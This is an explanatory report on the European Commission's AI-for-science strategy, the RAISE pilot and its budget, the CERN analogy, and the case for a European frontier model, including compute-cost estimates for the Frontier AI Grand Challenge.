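# The European Union's AI-for-science strategy, RAISE and the case for European frontier models

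## What the European Commission has planned since 2025

Since April 2025 the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), has pursued two public aims in artificial intelligence (AI). The first is to speed up scientific research, mainly through the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), a virtual institute that pools researchers, computing, data and funding. RAISE has been in a pilot phase since November 2025. The second aim is for European companies and laboratories to build general-purpose AI models that can rival those of the United States and China. Both aims require computing hardware, which the EU is short of. According to the Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025), the EU has less than 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, while the United States has 75% and China 15%.

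### What the Commission can do alone

The Commission can publish strategies on its own authority, and its AI plans of 2025 are all "communications", statements of intent that bind no government. It can also fund research directly through calls for proposals under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, and Digital Europe, a smaller programme for digital technology. But it can only propose new laws and budgets, which national governments and the European Parliament then decide on. The RAISE institute's long-term funding depends on their decision, because the Commission has left it to the EU budget for 2028 to 2034.

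The European Commission acknowledged in its science strategy that about 90% of public research funding in the EU comes from the national level. If the EU doubled its own research spending, total public research funding in Europe would rise by only about a tenth. The Commission therefore asked member states to amplify the European effort and suggested that they align their AI research agendas with its own.

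EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that has bought and run Europe's public supercomputers since 2018, works in a similar way. The EU, the member states and private partners contribute resources, and each machine needs a country or group of countries willing to host it.

### One comparison, three projects

Commission officials have often explained their AI plans by comparing them to CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European states founded CERN through a convention signed in 1953, and its member states fund it with annual contributions in proportion to the size of their economies. In return, their physicists share machines that no single country would have built.

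The comparison with CERN entered EU policy on 18 July 2024. Ursula von der Leyen, then a candidate for a second term as Commission president, promised to propose a European AI Research Council that would pool all of Europe's resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN". The promise, in *Europe's Choice* (von der Leyen, 2024), is one sentence long and gives no location, budget or legal form. The Commission's scientific advisers, who had earlier recommended a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science, recognised their idea in it. Their chair, Nicole Grobert, welcomed the proposal's progress the same day, the news site European Interest reported. But the advisers had advised against a single central institution, and their distributed design is more or less the opposite of CERN's layout.

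Seven months later, von der Leyen applied the CERN comparison to a different project. In the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, given in Paris on 11 February 2025, she announced AI gigafactories, which are large computing sites for training very large models. She said that with them the EU wanted to "replicate the success story of the CERN laboratory in Geneva". The EU would provide the computing infrastructure, and researchers, entrepreneurs and investors would work on it together. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), a news article published the same day, quotes her calling the partnership behind the gigafactories "akin to a CERN for AI". The article lists the AI Research Council separately, without the comparison.

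The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (April 2025) links both the gigafactories and the AI Research Council to CERN. It says the gigafactories are inspired by "the ambition that underlies CERN", and that the Council, by then also called RAISE, could "in this spirit" pool resources for AI scientists and for scientists who apply AI in other fields.

In October 2025 the Commission applied the label to RAISE. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, presented the new science strategy in her *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy* and said that it reflected the "CERN of AI" approach that von der Leyen had announced in February. In February, however, von der Leyen had used that name for the gigafactories. On the same day as Virkkunen's remarks, *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025),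 on the Commission's EURAXESS website for researchers, described RAISE as a virtual institute envisioned as a "CERN for AI". The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, uses the phrase for its own proposed institution, which would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI.

None of the Commission's three projects has what makes CERN durable:

| | Site | Founding treaty | Standing budget |
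|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | One laboratory near Geneva | Convention of 1953 | Annual contributions from member states |
| AI Research Council (2024) | None proposed | None | None |
| AI gigafactories (February 2025) | Several, in different countries | None; public-private partnerships | None; a fund to attract investment, plus grants |
| RAISE (October 2025) | None; a virtual institute | None | None; pilot money from Horizon Europe for 2026 and 2027 |

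The gigafactories are closest to CERN in hardware, and RAISE is closest in purpose, since it is meant for scientists from many countries to pool their resources. The most serious gap is probably the budget. CERN can plan a machine decades ahead because its members have made binding commitments to keep funding it, and no government has made such a commitment to RAISE.

### The AI Continent Action Plan

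The action plan of 9 April 2025 set the framework for the Commission's later AI plans. It has five strands: computing, data, the development and adoption of AI in important sectors, skills, and help for companies in complying with the AI Act. Adoption was a weak point, since only 13.5% of EU companies used AI in 2024. InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment, supported the plan. Von der Leyen explained in Paris that providers, investors and industry had pledged €150 billion of this, to which the EU initiative would add €50 billion.

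The computing strand is the most concrete. It includes AI factories, which are public supercomputer sites equipped for AI, with data, training and technical help for the companies and researchers who use them. By April 2025 EuroHPC had selected 13 AI factories across 17 member states and two other participating countries. The Commission put total investment in supercomputers and AI factories at €10 billion for 2021 to 2027. The best-equipped sites have up to 25,000 advanced AI processors. Start-ups, smaller companies and selected EU-funded research projects would get priority.

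An AI gigafactory is a much larger, industry-led site with more than 100,000 such processors. In the action plan, the Commission expected the EU and member states to contribute grants and private consortia to finance the rest, with help from a €20 billion fund. The EU and its member states will also buy computing time at the sites. The planned number of gigafactories grew from four in February 2025 to "up to 5" in April.

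The plan covers science only briefly. It lists healthcare, biotechnology and scientific discovery among the areas where gigafactories should support ambitious projects. Its only sentence on RAISE states that the institute "could" pool resources, and it promises a separate strategy for AI in science. Science comes last, after the cultural and creative industries, in the list of sectors where the Commission wanted to push the adoption of AI.

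The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy*, which followed in October 2025, gives frontier models more room. It defines general-purpose models as those that perform a wide range of tasks in flexible ways, and so can serve as the base for many applications. They differ from models built for one problem, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and is used by two million researchers. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the best current capability. This standard is relative, so a model can meet it one year and fail it the next without changing, which is awkward for a public programme that takes two or three years from announcement to result.

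In April, the Commission focused mostly on hardware. It expected the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap towards artificial general intelligence, AI that matches human capabilities across complex and diverse tasks. It argued that the AI factories could help train the current generation, but that the next would need far more computing power and data. It therefore planned the gigafactories, designed for models with hundreds of trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model that training sets). It offered the companies that would build such models easier access to capital through European investment funds. It also raised the possibility of public bodies becoming their customers. Public procurement accounts for over 15% of the EU's GDP, and the Commission wanted a preference for European suppliers in critical technologies. It did not yet name anyone who would build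 the model.

### Two strategies on one day

On 8 October 2025 the Commission published two strategies to carry out the plan. The first, Apply AI, is for industry and the public sector. Its central idea is an "AI first" policy, under which companies and public bodies should consider AI whenever they set out to solve a problem, while weighing the risks. Its measures for individual sectors include AI-powered screening centres for cancer and heart disease and support for AI models adapted to manufacturing. The Commission set aside around €1 billion for Apply AI from existing programmes, including Horizon Europe. The second, the AI in Science Strategy, is for researchers, and RAISE is its main instrument.

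In Apply AI, the European Commission explained how that strategy differs from its strategy for AI in science. Apply AI would cover research that advances AI technologies and their uptake in all sectors, while the science strategy would cover the uptake of AI in research across all disciplines. On this reading, frontier models belong to Apply AI and scientific uses to the science strategy. Apply AI includes the Frontier AI Initiative, a programme to bring Europe's leading companies and academic groups together to work on frontier models. The initiative includes EU-wide competitions whose winners get free time on EuroHPC supercomputers and make their models openly available.

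Work on frontier AI has a place in both strategies, however. RAISE has two objectives. One is "AI in science", the use of AI as a research tool in other disciplines. The other is "science for AI", basic research on AI itself, which according to Apply AI covers "safe and secure frontier AI" in particular. The Commission also planned to gather leading European AI laboratories under RAISE and have them contribute to the Frontier AI Initiative. Some of the money for RAISE may therefore go to research on AI rather than to fields such as biology, climate research or materials science.

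Virkkunen and Ekaterina Zaharieva, the commissioner for research, launched the RAISE pilot in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025. The European Commission's *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025) gives its funding as €107 million, €1 million less than in the strategy a month before. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones* reports that the EU had 19 AI factories and 13 "antennas" by the action plan's first anniversary in April 2026. The antennas are offices that give users in other countries remote access to a factory's supercomputer.

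The Commission had promised to open the official call for gigafactories in the last quarter of 2025, but it did not do so until 30 July 2026, by then for seven sites, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

Both aims gained new partners in the autumn of 2026. At a summit in Dublin in October, the Commission opened a scheme through which companies and foundations pledge models, computing capacity, data or training to researchers. The first participants included the Novo Nordisk Foundation, Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). For frontier models, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn had won the Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge in June. On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands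 and Poland joined the Commission in launching a research laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative, according to the French presidency's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026).

### Science first, or a frontier model first

People who broadly agree that Europe should spend more on AI disagree about whether scientific uses or a European frontier model should have first claim on scarce public money and processors. The two compete because training a large general-purpose model can occupy machines that many scientific projects would otherwise share. Europe already has strong laboratories and good data for scientific uses, but without a European frontier model, those laboratories may depend on American or Chinese suppliers.

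In its action plan, the Commission wrote that Europe needs leadership "both in developing and using AI". In its science strategy, it called the two objectives of RAISE "complementary and mutually supportive". Advances in AI would give scientists better tools, and close work between AI researchers and other scientists would help produce the next generation of AI. Von der Leyen came closer to prioritizing use in her Paris speech, when she said that the adoption of AI in industry and in response to Europe's main challenges "should be Europe's focus". A few minutes later, she announced the gigafactories for training very large models.

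## The case for putting science first, and how RAISE works

The argument for putting science first starts from Europe's existing strengths. The European Commission's AI in Science Strategy describes Europe as a global leader in curated scientific data, meaning data that specialists have checked, labelled and stored in a usable form. It also cites world-class research groups in many disciplines and an active community in basic AI research. The EU is much weaker in commercial AI, with 6% of the organisations active in AI worldwide and 3% of AI patents. If these figures are right, public money probably achieves more by bringing AI into strong laboratories than by trying to build an industry to match the American one.

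Until 2017, European researchers published more papers that applied AI than researchers anywhere else, but China and the United States have since overtaken them. The Commission blames scattered resources, poor access to computing and datasets, and global competition for talent. It also sees a problem in the fact that only 38% of Europeans trust scientific discoveries made with AI, and argues that Europe's emphasis on safe and explainable systems would help build that trust.

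### AlphaFold as an argument

The Commission's main example is AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years, whereas AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the molecules in the chain. Google DeepMind could train the model because scientists had spent decades working out protein structures by experiment and depositing them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The Commission particularly credits the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, an intergovernmental research organisation, for supplying high-quality experimental data. AlphaFold's creators won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

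AlphaFold is good evidence that publicly funded data can matter as much as the model, but weaker evidence that Europe will gain most from such data. Google DeepMind, which built AlphaFold, has its headquarters in London, outside the EU, and belongs to an American company. The Commission writes that private developers outside the EU build most of the leading biological AI models. European laboratories could use the same public data, but they probably lacked a large team of AI engineers with plenty of computing time and several years to spend on one problem.

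There is also an economic argument, which the Commission leaves mostly implicit. Any biologist can use a free protein database without leaving less of it for others, but its maintainers earn almost nothing from its users. Companies therefore tend to spend too little on such resources, and governments or charities have to pay. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 14. Horizontal Activities* (2026), a draft amendment from May that the Commission had not yet endorsed, proposes new actions to sustain a protein sequence database, genome annotation and Europe PMC, a free archive of life-science papers.

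The economic argument for public funding is weaker for AI tools. A drug company can patent a molecule found with a model, and large technology companies have set up their own AI-for-science teams because they expect the field to grow. Public money seems more necessary for shared data, training and basic research than for tools that a company could sell.

Thirteen European research organisations formed a consortium called SCIANCE to help the Commission build RAISE. Its coordinator, Jonas L'Haridon of the European Science Foundation, wants to connect researchers, facilities and AI expertise "in a way that truly reflects scientific priorities", according to Euro-BioImaging, a consortium member.

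### How the parts of RAISE fit together

RAISE is a virtual institute with no central laboratory. The Commission gives grants to groups of existing laboratories, which keep their own staff and equipment but agree on a research plan and share data and results. This is close to the distributed institute that the Commission's scientific advisers recommended.

The "AI in science" half of RAISE centres on thematic networks of excellence, each bringing together leading laboratories in one scientific field. The Commission's worked example is materials science, where the use of AI is growing by almost 50% a year.

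Suppose a materials network wants a better battery material. Its laboratories first agree which problems to tackle, then pool their measurements in a common format, using the standards of the Materials Commons, a planned EU data infrastructure for research on advanced materials. They use this data to train a foundation model, a large model that researchers can adapt to many tasks within the field. The model proposes compounds likely to have the right properties. An automated laboratory makes and tests the most promising ones and adds the results to the shared data, which should improve the next round of predictions. The Commission cites an estimate that AI and robotics working in such a loop could identify and validate new materials more than 1,000 times faster than conventional methods. This estimate of potential excludes the time a manufacturer needs to turn a new material into a product.

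The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 14. Horizontal Activities* (2025) sets the rules for the pilot network. One consortium will receive about €15 million. At least half of its members must have a record of developing AI tools for research. The consortium must keep at least 85% of the grant for its core work and can pass the rest to outside laboratories and experts, in grants of up to €60,000. According to slides for applicants on GOV.SI, the Slovenian government's website, materials scientists, not AI specialists, should lead the network. A similar network will cover agriculture and environmental pollution. Organisations established in China cannot take part in either network.

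Separate calls also fund laboratory automation. About three projects will add AI to laboratories that are already highly automated, so that the system can plan, run and analyse experiments under human supervision. The money is mainly for software, but applicants can buy equipment if they justify it. The first projects will focus on materials, and a smaller call covers food research.

The doctoral networks train young researchers from any discipline to use AI in their field. They follow the model of the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, the EU's scheme for research training and mobility.

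The Commission expects the networks to find the gaps in their field's data and then gather and curate what is missing. There is no separate call for this work. The Commission also plans "Data Labs" inside the AI factories to combine data from different sources and help researchers clean it. This work is needed because, by the Commission's own account, scientists cannot make full use of Europe's open databases. Many are scattered or incompatible, and privacy concerns and other barriers limit sharing.

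RAISE relies on the AI factories, and later the gigafactories, for computing. Horizon Europe is to pay up to €600 million for access to them. Researchers told the Commission that they struggle to get enough computing time or to use it well, and that they often turn to private providers as a result. EuroHPC now has a special route for science. EU-funded research projects that get priority on this route also skip the usual second review.

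### The half of RAISE that studies AI

*Apply AI*, on the Commission's research website CORDIS, contains the text of the "science for AI" call, which is for a single consortium of leading AI institutes. The institutes would form a distributed "European AI Institute", jointly supervise doctoral students and postdocs, and draw up a research agenda for reaching the next frontier in AI within five years. The consortium would do fundamental AI research, but should also seek links with the networks that use AI in other sciences. It is the pilot for the strategy's European Network of Frontier AI Labs.

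The consortium could not train a frontier model with €17 million, and the Commission has not asked it to. It could still develop methods that a European model later uses, and some of its members may want to work on such a model.

AI-for-science projects also overlap with work on general-purpose models. The materials network's foundation model would need some of the same skills and hardware as a general-purpose model. In October 2026 Mistral AI, a French developer of general-purpose models, announced a partnership with CERN to develop a foundation model that The Brussels Times reported would be the largest in physics. For the longer term, the Commission wants a "moonshot" project on forms of AI beyond large language models, according to Science|Business' *EU’s AI science plan gets mixed reception*. A government that puts RAISE first would therefore still fund some advanced AI research, though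 only about 16% of the pilot's budget goes to the "science for AI" call.

### The pilot's budget

Five of the pilot's six lines come from the Commission's work programme of December 2025. The other, for AI research institutes, belongs to a different part of Horizon Europe. Its budget appears in *Apply AI*, a page from Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants for EU digital research funding.

| Part of the pilot | Budget (€ million) | Grants expected |
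|---|---|---|
| Network for materials science | 15.0 | 1 |
| Network for agriculture and environmental pollution | 12.8 | 1 |
| Network of AI research institutes ("science for AI") | 17.0 | 1 |
| Doctoral networks | 30.0 | Not fixed |
| Laboratory automation, with an initial focus on materials | 29.0 | 3 |
| Laboratory automation for food research | 3.0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **106.8** | |

The total matches the €107 million that the Commission announced at the launch in November 2025. The €108 million in the strategy, a month earlier, was probably a preliminary estimate. The Commission also gives a figure of €100 million for the five lines in its work programme, but they add up to €89.8 million. The pilot includes the €75 million for networks and doctoral training that the Commission announced at the launch, since the three networks and the doctoral networks come to €74.8 million. The draft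 amendment of May 2026 would cut the larger automation call to €26.5 million and the pilot's total to €104.3 million.

Additional sums include €3 million for SCIANCE and the money for gigafactory access. The rest of the 2026–27 research programme will put at least €775 million into AI in science, according to the Horizon Europe Office in Ukraine's *Horizontal Activities*. That is just under €390 million a year, well below the Commission's figure of about €700 million for 2025, though the two figures may cover different programmes. The Commission aims to double its annual spending on AI in science by 2028.

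### Delivery up to December 2026

SCIANCE is the most concrete part of RAISE. It covers five pilot fields: physics and astronomy, materials, life sciences, earth sciences, and the social sciences and humanities. Its tasks are to identify research priorities in these fields and to test how a permanent RAISE secretariat could work. The RAISE Hub, a website where researchers can look for data, computing power and collaborators, opened on 15 October 2026, according to EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026). A forum and an observatory opened with it.

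The Commission has chosen one proposal for each of the three research networks. Ideal-ist's *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science (RAISE pilot) (RIA)* lists five proposals for the materials network, and the winner scored 15 out of 15. Six consortia competed for the agriculture and pollution network, and the winner scored 13. Ideal-ist lists four proposals for the AI research network. The Commission rejected one as inadmissible and another as ineligible, and the better of the remaining two won with 12.5. The results include no names. Ideal-ist estimates that the Commission will sign the grants in the second half of December, more than a year after the launch.

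The remaining €62 million, more than half of the pilot's funding, is further behind. Applications for the doctoral networks were due on 24 November 2026, and those for laboratory automation are due in February 2027.

The advisory board has been delayed the most. The Commission planned to set it up in the last quarter of 2025 but did not invite applications until June 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). Global Young Academy's *The European Commission is looking for AI experts* says the board will have 10 to 15 academics. Applications closed on 4 September. By then the Commission had written all the pilot's calls and evaluated the first proposals, so the board, which is supposed to steer RAISE, had no say in how the pilot spends its money.

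### Whether the pilot is too small

Critics can reasonably object that RAISE spreads a small budget over a large task. The pilot is worth about €53 million a year, while Horizon Europe put €1.6 billion into AI in 2025. The European Research Council, which funds individual scientists' own projects, awarded about €450 million for AI in science in 2023. If ten laboratories split the materials network's core budget equally over four years, each would get about €320,000 a year, enough for a few researchers but not for a new automated laboratory or a large training run.

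The Commission replies that RAISE should align other spending, most of which is national. A €15 million network could be good value if it persuades laboratories with much larger budgets to use common data formats and stop duplicating each other's work. The Commission will also fund just one network per field and four automation projects, instead of spreading the money thinly across many small ones, as is usual. It describes the current phase as a pilot and wants to expand RAISE from 2028.

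This is a fair defence of the design, but it depends on money that nobody has yet promised. The Slovenian slides give "Not at present" as the answer to a question about follow-up funding for the materials network. A laboratory has little reason to change its data formats or research agenda for a network that may end with its first grant. Uncertainty about what comes after the pilot is probably a bigger problem than the lack of a central building.

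EU projects are also slow to change direction, which matters more in AI than in most fields. One critic complained to Science|Business that applicants must define all their work in advance and cannot respond when the field changes. Zaharieva, the research commissioner, accepts the criticism and wants to let scientists change course mid-project.

### General-purpose models that do science

Since the Commission published its strategy, general-purpose models have started to do some of the science themselves, which raises the question of whether scientists still need specialised tools.

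The most striking case is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the American AI company Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026. He found it with Claude, the company's general-purpose model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

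*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) reports a more systematic test, in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. It reached the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. Several answers that graders first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions.

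This is a strong objection to specialised tools for theoretical work. Neither Claude nor GPT-6 Astra is a specialist system for number theory or physics, and it is hard to see why a public programme should spend years building one for calculations that a general-purpose model can do for under $3 each. Researchers in these fields mainly need access to the best general-purpose models, which RAISE offers only indirectly, through the scheme in which companies pledge models and computing time.

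The objection is much weaker for experimental science. Mathematicians and theoretical physicists can get a long way by reasoning from existing work, and they can often check an answer without a laboratory. Biologists and materials scientists need measurements, and reasoning can't supply the ones nobody has made. The problems that Chandra and colleagues set were also well defined, whereas much of research is deciding what to calculate.

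Drug development shows how much this matters. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used generative models specialised for drug discovery to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. The first patient received it in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually precedes approval, on 9 September 2026, according to the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026). Insilico calls this the first such trial of a drug from generative AI, and the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. A better model would not remove most of that wait, because doctors have to treat patients and observe the results. Rentosertib is evidence that a specialised model can produce a serious drug candidate, but the drug may still fail.

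None of these cases compares a specialised and a general-purpose model on the same problem. In experimental fields the two may well work together, with a general-purpose model choosing the next experiment and using a specialised model such as AlphaFold for predictions. The RAISE automation calls already allow for this, since they cover "agentic AI", systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. A laboratory could replace the general-purpose model whenever a better one appeared, but it would still need its instruments and data. The €32 million for laboratory automation therefore looks like a safer use of the pilot's money than training new scientific models that a general-purpose one might soon overtake. Curated data looks like a safer use for the same reason. It made AlphaFold possible, but the pilot has no separate budget line for it.

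## The case for a European frontier model

Scientists who want the best general-purpose models have to get them mostly from American companies, and supporters of a European frontier model object to this dependence. A supplier can raise its prices, withdraw a service or obey its government's order to cut off foreign customers, and European users would then have no equally good model to switch to.

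Von der Leyen told a summit of political and business leaders in Paris in early December 2026 that the United States and China had begun to "restrict access to advanced technologies" over the past year. She said Europe should therefore invest where dependence is riskiest (*8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, Hürriyet Daily News). The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank with its own plan for a "CERN for AI", warns in *Frontier AI initiative* of data theft, restrictions on service and unfavourable terms of trade.

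CFG also argues on security grounds that governments could use reliable AI against hybrid threats, such as sabotage and disinformation. Some of the research has both military and civilian uses, and CFG wants an institution with strict oversight to do it in-house. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, CFG considers it plausible that artificial general intelligence will arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and expects states to coerce each other more as a result.

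A European model could give Europe bargaining power without being the best in the world. If it were good enough to switch to, foreign suppliers would be less able to dictate terms. The gap with the best models would have to be fairly small, because a threat to switch to a much worse model is not very convincing.

Some supporters also claim that whoever lacks frontier models will fall behind in science. SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, runs its Next Frontier AI programme on this premise. The programme's *An initiative that defines our future* says that frontier technology decides "how science advances". Recent results from general-purpose models in mathematics and physics make this easier to believe, but they are evidence that scientists need to use frontier models, and European scientists can use American ones for as long as the companies sell them in Europe.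 CFG's argument about reproducibility is stronger, because a laboratory cannot repeat an experiment that used a closed model if the company has since changed or withdrawn the model. Open models solve that problem wherever they are made, because anyone can download and keep them.

### What the advocates want built

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, convened an Expert Forum on Frontier AI on 23 April 2026. Participants came from AI developers, industry, investors, universities, think tanks and governments. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which bars attributing views to individual participants (European Commission, *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*). In July the AI Office summarised the findings of more than 100 experts (European Commission, *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness*, 2026).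 The summary does not represent the Commission's official position.

The experts described Europe's position as modest for the size of its economy. Europe does world-class research and trains much of the world's AI talent, but it lacks the computing infrastructure and growth capital that frontier AI requires. The experts thought the next one to two years could be decisive. Their advice was mostly about conditions for private investors, who pay for most frontier development worldwide. Their first priority was computing and the energy to run it, followed by capital, legal certainty about training data, and talent. Only some also recommended that Europe back a few high-risk projects of its own.

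The experts treated access to foreign models as a separate task. Europe could bargain for it using its market size, regulation, industrial base and lead in some technologies that AI depends on. They called models below the frontier "an imperfect substitute" for the best ones, which is a reason to secure access to foreign models as well as build European ones.

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) puts more emphasis on access. Another group of experts drafted it between May and September, in a personal capacity and without outside funding. It describes guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial and names two ways to get it: securing foreign models or developing domestic ones. It covers both but concentrates on foreign models "because of the extremely high costs" of a successful European project. The experts share the worry of those who want a European model, but their paper is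 not a straightforward endorsement of building one.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wants a new non-profit laboratory with public and private funding. The laboratory would work on models that people can understand and control, and would hand successful projects to private investors. CFG would invite partners from Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In its earlier submission on RAISE, CFG suggested that RAISE itself should develop trustworthy models.

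The EU's special envoy for AI Industrial Strategy set the most urgent deadline, giving Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China. The envoy presented a blueprint to the Commission on 30 November 2026 and called for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). These measures would help manufacturers wanting to use AI at least as much as they would help a company wanting to train a frontier model.

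It is hard to know how seriously to take such deadlines, since Europe will still be able to train models in 2028. The best reason for haste is that the cost of developing a frontier model is rising, by a factor of 3.5 each year according to CFG. At that rate, a project that costs €100 million now would cost about €1.2 billion in two years.

### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The Commission's Frontier AI Initiative includes the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to train one large European model. The Commission and EuroHPC opened it on 13 February 2026, and applicants had two months to respond. According to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the winner had to propose a general-purpose model with "a computational capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters". The model should outperform the state of the art on a range of tasks and be open to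 public authorities, scientists and businesses. The winner gets up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year. EuroHPC had bought 12 supercomputers by then, according to EuroHPC JU (2026).

On 19 June the Commission chose EUROPA, the consortium led by Domyn, which promises an open-source model that works in all 24 official EU languages and performs at the forefront of global AI. Virkkunen said in the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) that the project would show "we can match the best while staying true to our values". The language promise is probably easier to keep. A model that covered all 24 languages would also be useful to public administrations in smaller countries, even if it fell behind in mathematics or programming.

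By the end of August, Domyn had access to EuroHPC's machines. OVHcloud, a French cloud company, had finished the initial training of a separate model on Jupiter, EuroHPC's supercomputer in Germany. Neither company had disclosed detailed specifications, according to InternetUA's *ШІ-суперкомп'ютер за 450 млн доларів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. Outsiders therefore had little basis for comparing either model with the leading ones.

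The threshold of 400 billion parameters is a poor guide to how good EUROPA's model will be. Parameter count measures a model's size, but models of the same size can differ enormously in ability, depending on the amount and quality of their training data and on how developers refine them after the initial training.

The amount of computation a model needs also depends on its design. A dense model uses all its parameters to process each piece of text. A "mixture of experts", the design the Commission encourages, uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each piece. A mixture of experts with 400 billion parameters might use only 40 billion at a time, and so need about as much computation as a dense model a tenth of its size.

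Several companies passed the threshold of 400 billion parameters before the competition opened. Meta released Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024. Mistral released Mistral Large 3, an open mixture-of-experts model with 675 billion parameters, in December 2025. Four months later, the Commission's experts still found that frontier development was concentrated largely outside the EU. A second European model above the threshold would not change that through size alone.

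### What the training run would cost

Engineers estimate the computation for a training run by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model reads), then by six. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

For a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the rule gives:

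6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

If each processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the run takes 9 × 10¹⁰ processor-seconds, or 25 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour). That speed is roughly 40% of the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022. The run would need about 2,850 processors running continuously for a year and, at an assumed price of €2 per GPU-hour, would cost €50 million.

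The estimate covers one successful training run. It excludes failed runs, smaller experiments, refinement of the finished model and salaries. Newer processors would need fewer hours. Meta reported about 31 million GPU-hours for its dense 405-billion-parameter model, which was trained on slightly more text, so the estimate is in the right range.

A mixture of experts takes much less compute to train. With 40 billion parameters active at a time, the same calculation gives 2.5 million GPU-hours. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 2.8 million for DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024 that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time.

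The Commission set EUROPA's prize as a share of EuroHPC's capacity, so its value in GPU-hours depends on how many processors EuroHPC has. For 2.5% to cover the dense run, EuroHPC would need about 114,000 comparable processors. It almost certainly has far fewer, since the best-equipped sites have up to 25,000 and several machines are older and much smaller. If EuroHPC had 60,000, an illustrative figure, the prize would be worth about 13 million GPU-hours.

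| | GPU-hours (million) |
|---|---|
| Dense model, 400 billion parameters (estimate) | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (reported by Meta) | 31 |
| Mixture of experts, 40 billion parameters active (estimate) | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (reported by DeepSeek) | 2.8 |
| EUROPA's prize, if EuroHPC has 60,000 comparable processors | 13 |

On these assumptions, EUROPA could complete only half of the dense run but could train the mixture of experts several times over, so it can probably build a model that meets the threshold. Matching the best models of 2027 is much harder, because at CFG's growth rate the leading developers would be spending at least twelve times as much as they did when DeepSeek published its results. More public hardware is coming, but perhaps too late for EUROPA's year of access. EuroHPC has ordered LUMI-AI, a supercomputer for Finland, under a contract worth €387.8 million (Helenius, 2026,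 *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*). It should start operating in the second half of 2027.

### A laboratory for new kinds of AI

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which France, Germany and five other countries launched with the Commission in December, is a larger project with a different purpose. According to the Élysée, the governments contribute time on public computers and private partners contribute money. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes a non-profit laboratory with €800 million in private pledges over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. That would leave between five and fourteen months before the envoy's deadline.

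The computing contribution could be worth more than the money suggests. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) puts it at 100 million GPU-hours a year, enough for four of the dense training runs above. The figure needs confirmation because AI agents write the site's summaries and no human reviews them before publication.

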